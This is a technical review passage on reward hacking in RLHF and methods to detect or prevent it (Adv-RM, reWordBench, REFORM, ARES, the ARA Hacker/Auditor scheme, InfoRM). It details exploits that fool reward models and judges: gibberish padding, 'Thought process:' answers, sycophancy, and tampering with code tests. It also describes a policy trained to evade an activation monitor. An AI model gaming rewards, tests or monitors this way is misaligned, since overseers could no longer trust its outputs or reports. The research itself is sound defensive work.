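The human judges found that replacing words with synonyms, an older attack on text classifiers, succeeded 13 to 20% of the time. Training a policy on the target's score for three times the optimal number of steps produced successful attacks 18 to 24% of the time. In the synthetic setting, these overoptimised policies mostly wrote good responses with small quirks, such as too much formatting. Ordinary overoptimisation is therefore an inefficient way to collect clear-cut exploits, even though the exploits are collected to prevent overoptimisation.

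Each target reward model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt. Llama-Nemotron gave high scores to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4 overrated responses without punctuation.

Llama 405B's figure of 24% is far below the human judges' 83%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the exploits may also fool language-model judges. Llama 405B and Llama-Nemotron come from the same model family, so a shared error is plausible, and a judge can easily overlook gibberish deep inside a long answer. The scoring rule may also have lowered the figure. A model judge's preference counted only if it stayed the same when the two responses swapped places, so an attack looked unsuccessful when the judge was undecided. But the rule alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because DeepSeek-R1's figure under the same rule was 71%.

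Bukharin and colleagues found that some attacks transferred weakly in cases involving the Skywork model, but none transferred between the two Nemotron models. This is partly a result of the method, because the search against Nemotron-4 rewarded only responses that Llama-Nemotron scored badly. An ensemble of these two models using the minimum rule would therefore have given those exploits a low score without retraining. The advantage of retraining is that the developer needs only one reward model afterwards.

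### What retraining gained

Each exploit becomes the rejected response in a new preference pair. The preferred response comes from the starting policy, and the target reward model must score it above that policy's average, which avoids teaching the reward model to prefer a poor answer. The target scores the exploit higher than the preferred response in every new pair, so each pair corrects a mistake the target makes. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then repeated the attack and retraining on the new model, and after two rounds the attack no longer succeeded.

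The main test used the retrained reward models in ordinary policy training. On real preference data, policies kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. In the synthetic setting, final gold scores were higher and response length grew less. Adv-RM matched or beat two ensembles, one using the mean and the other the mean minus a standard-deviation penalty. RRM, an earlier method that adds pairs containing responses to unrelated prompts, was a strong competitor on real data, though its training runs were less stable.

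Most of Adv-RM's benefit came late in training. It raised the best gold score reached during a run only slightly, so a developer who stopped a conventional run at its peak would have lost little. But finding that peak requires a reliable measure of real quality, and the timing matters less with a reward model that stays accurate for longer. Two language models and Llama-Nemotron graded the policies trained on real data, and all three may miss exploits that people would notice.

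Adding more than about 1,000 exploits made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the exploits are too similar to one another, so the reward model overfits to them. For instance, if most of the added responses lack punctuation, the reward model may learn to give too much credit for punctuation. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%.

Conventional RLHF took 224 A100-hours, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Adv-RM took 672 hours for three successive reward models, two adversarial policies and the final policy. These account for all 672 hours, so the total seems to leave out the comparison model. An extra ensemble member of the same size would add about 32 hours of training, although the ensemble also takes more compute each time it scores a response.

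### Exploits it misses and mistakes it copies

Adv-RM cannot collect exploits that both reward models overrate, and its weighted objective also pushes the search away from them. For example, most members of Eisenstein and colleagues' ensemble rewarded turning every reply into a list. If both of Adv-RM's reward models give such a reply a score of 3, the adversarial policy gets 3 − 30 = −27 and learns to avoid lists. The retrained reward model then overrates lists as much as before. When the attack stops succeeding after two rounds, this is evidence that errors on which the two models differ have become harder to find, but the shared errors may be unchanged.

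A comparison model with different weaknesses would help. The two reward models in the synthetic experiments differed only in their random seed, so they probably shared many errors. Llama-Nemotron was a more independent check on the Skywork model because the two had different base models and developers.

Another risk is that some labels are wrong. The method treats a response that passes the filter as bad because the comparison model scored it low, but nobody checks the response, and the comparison model can be wrong too. If it unfairly marks down short answers, a short, correct answer might score 1.0 with the target and −2.0 with the comparison model. That answer would earn the adversarial policy 21 points and enter the new data as a rejected response, and retraining would teach the target the same mistake.

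The human judgements give some idea of how often this happens. For Nemotron-4, people did not prefer the other response in 21% of pairs, though some of these were probably ties. Random errors at that rate would not be unusual for preference data, but consistent errors would do more damage. Bukharin and colleagues retrained smaller reward models, with 8 billion parameters, rather than the three large ones, so the error rate in the retraining data may differ. Having people check a few hundred of the 1,000 pairs would give an estimate at a modest cost.

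### Transformations written by hand

Researchers can test a reward model without training an attacker, by applying changes that should not affect its judgement. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such changes to the pairs in RewardBench. Some wrap the text in quotation marks, add spaces around punctuation or introduce typos. Others are specific to a subject. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, for example, the preferred solution always has its final answer in a box and the rejected one always has it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping these formats reduced one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so part of its original accuracy came from preferring boxed answers.

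All ten reward models tested lost accuracy, and some did worse than random guessing after certain changes. Among seven conventional reward models, the one with the best original accuracy lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes. A developer who picks a reward model by its RewardBench ranking may therefore not get the most robust one.

Wu and colleagues also trained a more robust reward model. They had a language model paraphrase each training response y into a new version ỹ, and minimised

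(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))², with α = 10,

where s is the human rating. The second term penalises the reward model for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. It needs no label for the paraphrase beyond the assumption that its quality is the same, so it avoids Adv-RM's risk of copying another model's errors. The table gives accuracy on the original pairs and on the transformed ones.

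| Part of RewardBench | Standard: original (%) | Standard: transformed (%) | Robust: original (%) | Robust: transformed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that the loss of accuracy from transforming difficult chat pairs roughly halved, from 16.6 to 8.7 percentage points. More than half of that improvement comes from lower accuracy on the original pairs, and on safety the robust model did worse on both original and transformed pairs. It did gain accuracy on transformed chat and reasoning pairs, which is more impressive because the training used only paraphrases. When Wu and colleagues used each reward model to choose the best of 64 responses or to select responses for further training, the robust model's outputs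 won up to 59% of comparisons against the standard model's. Llama-3-70B-Instruct both judged these comparisons and wrote the training paraphrases, so its preferences may have affected the result, although the overall result held after controlling for length.

These tests don't measure susceptibility to exploits, because most of the changes apply to both responses in a pair and no policy trains against the reward model to find the change that raises the reward most. Wu and colleagues expect attacks trained against a particular model to do more damage. Adv-RM's results fit that expectation, with success rates several times those of synonym replacement.

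Researchers still use changes chosen in advance. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) compares its training method with RRM on reWordBench. *BiasReducer* (2026) works with seven predefined response attributes, including length, formatting and confidence, and compares its method with fine-tuning on pairs built around such attributes. With a fixed list, researchers can easily see which biases a repair has covered, but the list can only include biases they already suspect.

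### Labels without a comparison model

Some responses are certain to be bad because of how they are made. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found such a case when a training run collapsed. The reward came from a judge, a 72-billion-parameter language model that compared each answer with a reference answer and output yes or no. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge marked them correct.

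Zhao and colleagues tested ten empty responses of this kind, including a blank space and a colon, on a range of judges. The response "Thought process:" alone fooled two open models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, on about 60 to 90% of questions, depending on the benchmark. A single punctuation mark fooled GPT-4o up to 35% of the time. Majority voting did not reliably help, which is expected if the judge makes the same mistake each time.

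To build a more robust judge, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from an existing training set of 160,000, generated a solution to each, and kept only its first sentence. A typical example is a statement that we need to find two sets and then their intersection. These sentences contain no answer, so the label "no" is almost certainly right. They added these examples to the original set and trained judges with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

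The new judges accepted almost none of the ten empty responses on most benchmarks, although none of the ten appeared in the added training data. The 7-billion-parameter judge also agreed closely with human verdicts on ordinary answers, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.90. The added examples explain only part of the resistance to empty responses, because a judge trained from the same base model on the original 160,000 examples alone already accepted at most 0.5% of them on one benchmark. The added examples made a clearer difference on a set of open-ended reasoning questions, where that judge accepted a blank space 11.5% of the time and the new one 0.1%.

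Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, describe a more general approach called REFORM, which also works without a comparison model. They train a policy on the preference data with every pair reversed, so that it learns to write responses that people would reject. At each step, the procedure takes the k most likely next tokens under this policy π⁻ and chooses the one that maximises

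r(x, y₁…yᵢ) + α · log π⁻(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁).

The first term pushes the response towards a high proxy reward and the second keeps it fluent, which should produce a bad response with a high score. Steering a normal policy towards low scores produces good responses that the reward model underrates. The search is approximate because the reward model has to score unfinished responses, although it was trained only on complete ones.

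Pathmanathan and Huang generated new good and bad responses for the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which earlier work had found to be especially influential. They kept a new bad response only if it outscored the original preferred response, and a new good one only if it scored below the original rejected response. This enlarged the training data by about 10%, compared with an eightfold increase for RRM. The retrained reward models lost less accuracy on average when responses contained padding, repetition or misspelled harmful words, but did slightly worse when harmful words were capitalised. On 512 unaltered test pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset (three pairs) and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other (nine pairs).

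REFORM's average results overstate how well it finds exploits, which are bad responses with high scores. It clearly beat random edits and attribute-based prompting at finding good responses with low scores, but for exploits the simpler methods also worked and REFORM's coverage dropped. Its labels also depend on the preference data. If raters consistently favoured long answers, a policy trained on reversed preferences would tend to write short ones, and the search would rarely produce the padded answers that the reward model overrates. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 checked whether the generated responses were as good or bad as intended, which helps with individual labels but cannot reveal exploits that the search never generates.

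### Searching again after the repair

Repeating the search on the repaired system directly measures how much the repair accomplished. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this for safety training, in which a reward model should give harmful answers low scores. Its attacker is a language model that combines a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic into a prompt, such as one in which a forensics expert wants a fake video for a courtroom demonstration. The attacker also writes a harmful and a safe response. When a prompt exposes a failure, its components become up to 40% more likely to appear in later prompts, before a cap and rescaling.

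The method classifies failures by whether the reward model, the policy, or both went wrong. In the first case, the reward model scores the attacker's harmful response too highly, but the policy behaves safely. In the second, the policy writes a harmful response, but the reward model correctly gives it a low score. In the third and worst case, the policy writes a harmful response and the reward model gives it a high score, so further training would reinforce it. Liang and colleagues retrain the reward model before training the policy against it, because a policy trained against the old scores would learn from the same errors.

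They applied this to a policy with 1.7 billion parameters and a reward model with 4 billion. The share of search prompts that found failures fell from 63.5% before the repair to 4.3% after it. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of safe responses rose from 75% to 95%. Repairing the reward model seems to have mattered, since the share of safe responses was 86% with the original reward model and 3,000 attack prompts, but 91% when both components were repaired with only 2,000 examples. Wrongful refusals of harmless requests rose from 7% to 10%. The whole procedure took about 13 hours on eight A100s.

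A separate language model judged which responses were harmful. Three security researchers checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with all the "safe" ones and 96% of the "unsafe" ones. ARES's labels are therefore better supported than Adv-RM's, but they serve a narrower purpose, and clear harm is easier to recognise than a subtly padded or evasive answer.

Liang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining 4.3% to ambiguous requests and argue that removing them would make the policy refuse too much. The low rate may also reflect the limits of the search, which draws on a fixed set of topics, personas, goals and tactics. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the search covers only single-turn text and was not designed for attacks that append an optimised string to the prompt. A harder test would attack the repaired reward model with a different search method, such as an adversarial policy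 trained directly on the reward model's scores.

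## Training an auditor on the reward model's internal activations

Retraining a reward model on adversarial examples corrects the errors the search found. But the corrected model still gives each response only one score, and the next policy may learn new ways to raise it. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) leave the reward model unchanged and train a second network, the Auditor, to check it. The Auditor uses the reward model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes on the way to a score, to estimate whether a response is genuine or an exploit.

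Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA) has two stages. In the first, a language model called the Hacker trains to earn high rewards from the frozen reward model while looking genuine to the Auditor, and the Auditor trains on the exploits that the Hacker finds. The second stage is ordinary policy training, except that the Auditor's confidence scales each reward. Beigi and colleagues tested ARA on three kinds of reward hacking: sycophancy, length bias in summaries, and code gaming. They measured sycophancy by whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. In code gaming, a model hard-codes the expected outputs or tampers with the tests instead of solving the problem.

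### What the activations add to the score

A reward model's final layer usually computes the score as w · h, where h is the list of activations from the previous layer and w is a list of learned weights. The score therefore depends on only one direction in the space of activations. Suppose a reward model had two activations and scored responses using only the first. Responses with activations (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 5.0) would get the same score, even if the second activation were large only for padded answers.

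In ARA, the Auditor receives all 4,096 numbers in h. It is a neural network with three or four hidden layers and 25 to 50 million parameters, much smaller than the experiments' policies, which have 7 or 8 billion. Its output A is the estimated probability that the response is genuine, so 1 − A can serve as a suspicion score.

Auditors with 5 to 10 million parameters reached an AUC of only 0.65 to 0.76. Performance levelled off at 25 million parameters for length bias, 35 million for sycophancy and 50 million for code gaming. Beigi and colleagues attribute this order to how subtle each exploit is, since length is a surface feature and test manipulation is not.

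Like reward heads on a shared network, even a larger Auditor cannot separate two responses whose activations are identical.

### Choosing examples without a human label

The Auditor needs examples of both genuine responses and exploits. Beigi and colleagues took the genuine examples from the preferred responses in the preference data and also checked them against a quality measure for each task. The exploits come from the Hacker, but some of its high-scoring responses are good answers, so labelling every high-scoring response as an exploit would give the Auditor incorrect training labels.

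ARA selects exploits by comparing each Hacker response with the preferred and rejected responses to the same prompt. Write h_w, h_l and h_h for the activations of the preferred, rejected and Hacker responses, and R_w, R_l and R_h for their rewards. The selection score is

S = (1 − C) · G,

where

- C is the cosine of the angle between h_w − h_l and h_h − h_l
- G = max(0, (R_h − R_w)/|R_w − R_l|).

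A small constant in each denominator prevents division by zero. G measures how far the Hacker's reward exceeds that of the preferred response, in units of the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. C is 1 if the Hacker's response and the preferred response depart from the rejected one in the same direction, and it falls as the directions diverge. A high S therefore means that a response earned more reward than the preferred one by moving in a different direction.

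Suppose the activations have two dimensions, with the rejected response at (0, 0) and the preferred one at (1, 0), and rewards of 1 and 2. A Hacker response at (1, 3) with a reward of 4 has G = 2 and C = 0.32, so S is about 1.37. If the response were at (4, 0) instead, C would be 1 and S would be zero, whatever its reward. S would also be zero for a response with a lower reward than the preferred one.

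The second case points to a serious gap. If people preferred the longer of two summaries, the direction from rejected to preferred may partly represent length. A summary that is far too long could then lie further in that direction and never enter the training data as an exploit. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that ARA may miss failures that follow the local preference direction or come from faults in the preference data. Many of the shared errors that defeat ensembles are of this kind.

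The rule can also mislabel good answers. If the preferred response is more polite than the rejected one, and the Hacker writes a response that is no more polite but more accurate, that response may earn a high reward in a different direction and count as an exploit. Small gaps between the preferred and rejected rewards also inflate G. Beating the preferred response by 0.5 gives G = 10 when the gap is 0.05, but G = 0.5 when the gap is 1.

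The angle may also separate responses less sharply than the two-dimensional example suggests, because both directions start from the rejected response and so tend to point partly the same way. If the three responses were unrelated points at equal distances from one another, C would be 0.5. For many Hacker responses, S could then be little more than half of G, and the selection would depend mostly on excess reward.

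### The Auditor's two losses

The Auditor trains on the sum of two losses. The main one is binary cross-entropy:

L_BCE = −E[log A] over genuine responses − E[log(1 − A)] over exploits.

An exploit adds 2.30 to the loss if the Auditor assigns it a 90% probability of being genuine, but only 0.69 if the Auditor assigns it 50%, so training concentrates on confident mistakes.

The other is a contrastive loss, which acts on an intermediate representation inside the Auditor. For each response i, the Auditor computes a vector zᵢ of length 1. The loss favours vectors that are similar within a class and different between classes:

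L_con = −Σᵢ (1/|P(i)|) · Σₛ log[exp(zᵢ · zₛ/t) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ · zₐ/t)].

Here P(i) is the set of other responses in the batch with the same label as i, s runs over P(i), and a runs over every response in the batch except i. The temperature t controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. The main experiments use t = 0.1, which makes a similarity of 0.9 count about 55 times as much as one of 0.5. With t = 0.5, it would count about twice as much. The total loss is L_BCE + 0.1 · L_con.

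Beigi and colleagues removed parts of the Auditor to see how much each contributed. The table shows the average AUC across the three kinds of hacking, and how the policies trained in stage two behaved.

| Auditor | Average AUC | Sycophancy (%) | Code gaming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner representation frozen | 0.70 | 47.8 | 42.6 |
| No projection head | 0.72 | 45.5 | 37.9 |
| Contrastive loss only | 0.73 | 44.2 | 34.8 |
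| Cross-entropy only | 0.76 | 40.6 | 26.2 |
| Both losses | 0.82 | 36.4 | 18.4 |

Better detection went with less hacking in every row. This is evidence that the gains in stage two depend on the Auditor's ability to rank responses, not just on lowering the rewards.

### Training the Hacker

The Hacker starts as a copy of the ordinary starting policy and trains with PPO to maximise

E[R + 0.5 · log A] − 0.1 · KL.

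The logarithm penalizes obvious exploits heavily. The penalty is about 0.05 for a response with A = 0.9 and 1.15 for one with A = 0.1. The Hacker can still gain from an exploit that the Auditor detects if the reward model overrates it by more than the penalty. The KL term discourages gibberish.

Adv-RM, the adversarial method from Bukharin and colleagues, uses a comparison reward model to identify exploits, so it misses those that both reward models overrate. The objective of ARA's Hacker involves only one reward model, so the Hacker could find an exploit that every member of an ensemble would reward. However, S must still select that exploit before the Auditor can learn from it.

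Beigi and colleagues also tried training the Hacker on the reward from stage two, which multiplies R by a power of A. The "verified exploit yield" fell from 0.71 to 0.44 because the Hacker drifted towards writing good answers, which have both a high R and a high A. The policies trained afterwards were also more sycophantic, at 39.8% instead of 36.4%.

### Keeping the two in balance

An Auditor that learns too slowly misses new exploits, but one that learns too quickly rejects nearly everything the Hacker writes, which gives the Hacker little information about what to change. ARA starts with 200 warm-up steps, in which the Auditor updates once for every five Hacker updates. After that, the Auditor updates only while its average confidence in recent Hacker responses is above 0.5, meaning the Hacker is evading detection.

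An Auditor trained only on the latest exploits could stop detecting earlier ones, and the Hacker could then reuse them. A replay buffer therefore stores up to 1,000 past Hacker responses. A response enters the buffer if its S is high and the Auditor still classifies it as genuine. When the buffer is full, it first drops the responses that the Auditor now detects easily. Each batch of exploits mixes responses from the current Hacker with ones from the buffer.

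The Hacker also trains against a slowly changing copy of the Auditor. Each update sets the copy's weights to 99.5% of their old values plus 0.5% of the Auditor's current weights, so the contribution of the old weights halves about every 138 updates. This keeps the Hacker from adapting to every small change in the Auditor.

These measures made a moderate difference. Without the warm-up, the average AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.77 and the policy's gaming rate rose from 18.4% to 25.5%. Cutting the buffer from 1,000 responses to 250 had nearly the same effect, while doubling it to 2,000 hardly changed anything. Reducing the weight of the incentive to evade the Auditor from 0.5 to 0.1 did more harm, lowering the AUC to 0.75 and raising the gaming rate to 29.6%. Increasing the weight to 1.0 reduced gaming slightly but lowered the policy's helpfulness score from 78.6 to 73.9.

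### Multiplying the reward by the Auditor's confidence

In stage two, a new policy trains with PPO on the gated reward

R_gated = R · A^γ.

The exponent γ, which sets the severity of the gate, is 2 for sycophancy and length and 3 for code gaming. With γ = 2, a response with a reward of 0.90 and a confidence of 0.89 keeps 0.90 × 0.89² = 0.71, while one with a reward of 0.89 and a confidence of 0.21 keeps only 0.89 × 0.21² = 0.04. The proxy rewards are almost equal, but the first gated reward is about 18 times the second. A genuine response also loses three quarters of its reward if its confidence is only 0.5.

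Multiplication works as intended only if rewards are not negative. Subtracting 1 from both scores in the example would leave the reward model's preferences unchanged, but the rewards would become −0.10 and −0.11. Gating would change them to −0.08 and −0.005, so PPO would favour the suspect response. Raw scores can easily be negative because the Bradley-Terry loss does not fix a zero point. A developer who uses this gate must first put the scores on a non-negative scale, and the choice of zero affects the gate's strength. Subtracting a penalty such as λ · log(1/A) from the reward would avoid the problem, because it lowers the reward of a suspect response whatever the sign of the score.

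An earlier version of the paper varied γ from 0, which is ordinary PPO, to 8. Task performance improved as γ increased to the chosen values, then declined. This suggests that moderate gating redirected training towards useful behaviour instead of merely constraining the policy.

### Results on Llama-3.1-8B

The revised paper tests ARA on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The table shows the Llama-3.1-8B results. The ensemble uses the mean rule. The retraining row reports ordinary RLHF, without an Auditor, using a new reward model trained on ARA's Hacker responses.

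| Method | Sycophancy (%) | Helpfulness | Summary length (tokens) | Code gaming (%) | Code solved, first attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1 | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| Ensemble | 49.8 | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6 | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4 | 37.3 |
| Retraining on Hacker data | 43.1 | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| ARA | 36.4 | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

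ARA had the least reward hacking in all three scenarios and kept nearly all of the helpfulness that PPO gained. Its summaries overlapped most with the reference summaries. GPT-4o picked ARA's responses over the starting policy's in 65 to 72% of comparisons, compared with 59 to 66% for Adv-RM. The other two language models showed the same pattern.

PPO raised sycophancy by 33.5 percentage points over the starting policy. ARA prevented about 93% of that increase and about 73% of the increase in code gaming. The policy trained with ARA still gamed the tests almost five times as often as the model did before RLHF, so the Auditor left a considerable incentive to cheat.

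The retraining row helps separate the value of the Hacker's data from that of the Auditor. On code gaming, retraining with that data did 4.1 percentage points better than Adv-RM, and adding the Auditor without retraining did 13.9 points better than retraining. The comparison is reasonable but favours ARA in one respect. The Hacker searched for errors in the original reward model, which ARA still uses. Retraining produces a different reward model, which may have new errors that nobody has searched for. For this reason, Bukharin and colleagues repeated their search after retraining.

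The results table has no error bars, although Beigi and colleagues list three random seeds among their settings. The paper's earlier version also tested Llama-2-7B, which allows a rough check. ARA scored 38.4% on sycophancy and 19.6% on code gaming in that version, and 39.1% and 21.8% in the revised one. These differences are small compared with ARA's lead over the other methods.

Tuning is a larger concern. The results for the default settings in the sensitivity tests exactly match those of the main experiment, so Beigi and colleagues may have chosen the settings using the measures they report. A poor choice can cancel much of the benefit. With a contrastive temperature of 0.5, for instance, code gaming rose to 35.0%, which is worse than retraining alone. A developer without a good measure of gaming would have trouble choosing a temperature.

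The method also takes substantial compute and engineering work. Training took about 72 hours on eight A40 GPUs, and the developer has to maintain a Hacker, an Auditor and a replay buffer on top of the usual reward model and policy.

### Transfer to other kinds of exploit

A useful Auditor should detect exploits that its Hacker did not find. Beigi and colleagues trained one Auditor on each of the three kinds of hacking and tested each Auditor on all three kinds. The table gives the AUC.

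| Exploits in the test | Sycophancy Auditor | Length Auditor | Code Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic replies | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Overlong summaries | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Gamed code tests | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.84 |

Detection transferred well between sycophancy and length bias, but transfer to or from code gaming was only slightly better than guessing. In a plot of the reward model's activations, sycophantic and overlong responses occupy nearly the same region, while code exploits form a separate cluster. The first two may exploit the same superficial signs of helpfulness, or sycophantic replies may tend to be long, in which case the Auditor could detect both through length.

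The exploits themselves transferred more widely. Training a Hacker only on code gaming raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in the training rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. A developer may therefore face kinds of exploits that the Auditor has not learned to detect.

ARA's protection in stage two also partly carried over to other kinds of reward gaming. In the earlier version, with Llama-2-7B, a policy gated by a sycophancy Auditor wrote summaries averaging 178 tokens, compared with 347 for plain PPO. It also gamed 48.2% of code problems, down from 61.3%. Beigi and colleagues describe the code result as weaker but still meaningful transfer.

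That seems generous, because PPO with an ordinary KL penalty had a gaming rate of 48.5% in the same experiments, and the length Auditor did slightly worse at 51.6%. An uninformative gate could act much like a stronger KL penalty. If an Auditor gave every response a confidence of 0.5, a γ of 2 would cut all rewards to a quarter while leaving the KL penalty unchanged. Unless the training code rescales the rewards, this is equivalent to quadrupling the KL penalty. Comparing the gate with a constant multiplier of the same average size would separate this effect from real detection.

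Training one Auditor on all three kinds of exploit worked nearly as well as training separate ones, with 39.2% sycophancy, 165 tokens and 21.4% code gaming. This is practical for known exploits, but it does not help with kinds left out of the Auditor's training.

### Exploit or author?

Beigi and colleagues took precautions against shortcuts in the Auditor's training and testing. Prompts for both classes come from the same distribution, so the Auditor cannot separate them by topic. Quality checks on preferred responses reduce the risk of labeling bad answers as genuine. For one test, they selected 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with proxy rewards above 0.85. The average rewards were 0.91 and 0.89, so the reward was almost no help in telling them apart.

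According to the earlier version, the Auditor gave the genuine answers among these responses an average confidence of 0.82 and the exploits 0.19, a gap of 0.63. GPT-4, which judged only the text, produced a gap of 0.44. Some of the exploits were therefore visible in the text, but the activations seem to make them easier to separate from genuine answers.

None of these controls removes the effect of who wrote the responses. The genuine test responses come from the preference data, and the exploits come from a language model trained to hack. An Auditor could do well by recognising the hacking model's habits, such as favourite phrases or formatting, without learning what makes an answer bad. The 500 genuine responses also come from the same pool as the Auditor's positive training examples, and the paper does not state that they were held out. If its training included some of them, the Auditor's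 confidence in them would be inflated.

The same shortcut could explain part of the success in stage two. An Auditor that recognises preferred responses works like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one model learns to imitate real data and another learns to spot the imitations. Gating by the Auditor's confidence would push the policy to imitate the preferred responses. Since Beigi and colleagues had checked those responses for quality, imitating them would probably reduce sycophancy, padding and cheating. The policy would improve even if the Auditor could not tell a good answer from an exploit by the same author.

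A better test would take both genuine responses and exploits from one policy. This is difficult because a policy that has learned to hack writes few genuine high-reward responses. In the three scenarios, the policy's high-reward outputs contained 32 genuine responses against 74 exploits, 10 against 109, and 2 against 303. With two genuine responses, the estimated false-alarm rate can only be 0, 50 or 100%. Sampling checkpoints from several stages of training would supply more genuine responses, though writing style could still change between checkpoints.

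*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains a linear classifier on the policy's activations, rather than the reward model's, to distinguish an ordinary adapter from one trained to hack rewards. The test prompts are new, but there is a similar ambiguity because the labels still show which adapter produced the activations, not whether each response is an exploit.

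### Error rates that do not match the AUC

Beigi and colleagues also report how often the Auditor misclassifies each class. For sycophancy the two error rates are 6.8% and 8.6%. These figures put a lower limit on the AUC for the same responses. At the chosen threshold, every correctly classified genuine response has a higher confidence than every correctly classified exploit. The proportion of correctly ranked pairs is therefore at least

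0.932 × 0.914 = 0.85.

The reported AUC for sycophancy is 0.82, which would be impossible if it were measured on the same data as the error rates. The error rates also imply an AUC of at least 0.89 for length bias and 0.90 for code gaming, but the reported values are 0.79 and 0.84. Most likely, the error rates and the AUCs come from different test sets, and the set used for the AUCs was harder.

The difference matters for flagging individual responses. If suspicion scores for exploits and genuine answers were normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with an AUC of 0.82 would catch only about 36% of exploits at a false-alarm rate of 5%. In a batch of 10,000 responses with 100 exploits, it would flag about 36 exploits and 495 genuine answers. The reported error rates suggest a far better detector. Until the test sets are clear, the AUC is the safer guide to performance on new responses.

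An imperfect detector can still improve training, because PPO averages over many responses and exploits only have to earn less than genuine answers overall. The case for using ARA to reduce damage from reward gaming is therefore stronger than the case for using it to flag single responses.

### The frozen Auditor and the lack of replications

Training of the Auditor stops before stage two begins, which keeps the reward stable. Beigi and colleagues argue that the Auditor will remain reliable because the Hacker was trained explicitly to evade it, and ordinary policy training puts less pressure on it.

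The formulas give some reason to doubt that the pressure is milder. In the Hacker's objective, a small increase in log A adds half as much as an equal increase in R. Under the gated reward, it adds γ · R times as much, which is 1.8 for γ = 2 and R = 0.9. If both stages use the same reward scale, the new policy therefore gains more from looking genuine, relative to raising the proxy reward, than the Hacker did. The KL penalty is also weaker, at 0.05 instead of 0.1. But the learning rate is half as high, and the policy gains little from small improvements to a response that the Auditor strongly suspects. Continuing training while people or an independent measure check the results would test the argument directly, since a frozen Auditor cannot adapt to a policy that learns to evade it.

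No independent group appears to have replicated ARA. Replicating the code experiment would first require identifying its dataset, because the paper leaves the citation blank. Results from related detectors are mixed. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on logical reasoning questions and found that a linear classifier on hidden representations stayed near 50% throughout. This shows that hacking is not always easy to find in a network's activations, but it does not contradict ARA, whose Auditor is nonlinear and uses a reward model's activations.

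*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that linear probes, small classifiers trained on a network's activations, were highly sensitive to response length when they used the last token or an average over all tokens. The policy easily evaded them as its responses grew longer during training. A probe that learns which tokens to focus on gave scores that were robust to length. ARA's Auditor also receives only one list of activations per response, and its exploits include summaries more than twice as long as the starting policy's. Comparing genuine answers and exploits of equal length would show how much of the Auditor's AUC depends on length.

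## Measuring gamed outputs as outliers in the reward model's representation

The Auditor in ARA learns from examples of exploits, so it works best on the kinds its Hacker found. Outlier detection needs only a sample of ordinary responses. A developer records where the starting policy's responses lie in the reward model's internal representation and treats any response far from them as suspect. This works if exploits lie far from ordinary responses and good answers do not. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in a reward model they had trained to compress its representation.

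### What the compression keeps

InfoRM uses an information bottleneck, a training objective that limits how much a network can remember about its input:

maximise I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y).

X is the text that the reward model reads, S is the compressed representation, and Y is the human preference label. The mutual information I(S; Y) measures how much S reveals about Y, so the first term favours a representation that predicts which response people preferred. The second term penalizes whatever else S reveals about the text, and β controls the strength of the penalty.

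These quantities are impractical to compute exactly, so Miao and colleagues maximise a lower bound on the objective. For each response, a language model outputs a mean m and a standard deviation b for every coordinate of the representation, which has 128 coordinates in the best setting. Training then draws each coordinate at random as s = m + b · ε, where ε is standard normal noise. A small network g converts the coordinates into a reward. For each preference pair, training maximises

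log σ(g(s⁺) − g(s⁻)) − β · (K⁺ + K⁻), where K = ½ · Σ (m² + b² − 1 − log b²).

The first part is the usual preference objective. K is the KL divergence between the response's distribution and standard normal noise, summed over the coordinates. A coordinate with m = 0 and b = 1 adds nothing to K, but it carries no information about the response. One with m = 2 and b = 0.1 adds 3.8 nats. At β = 0.1, the best value in the paper's tests, this lowers the overall objective by 0.38, so the coordinate is worth using only if it raises the preference part by more than that.

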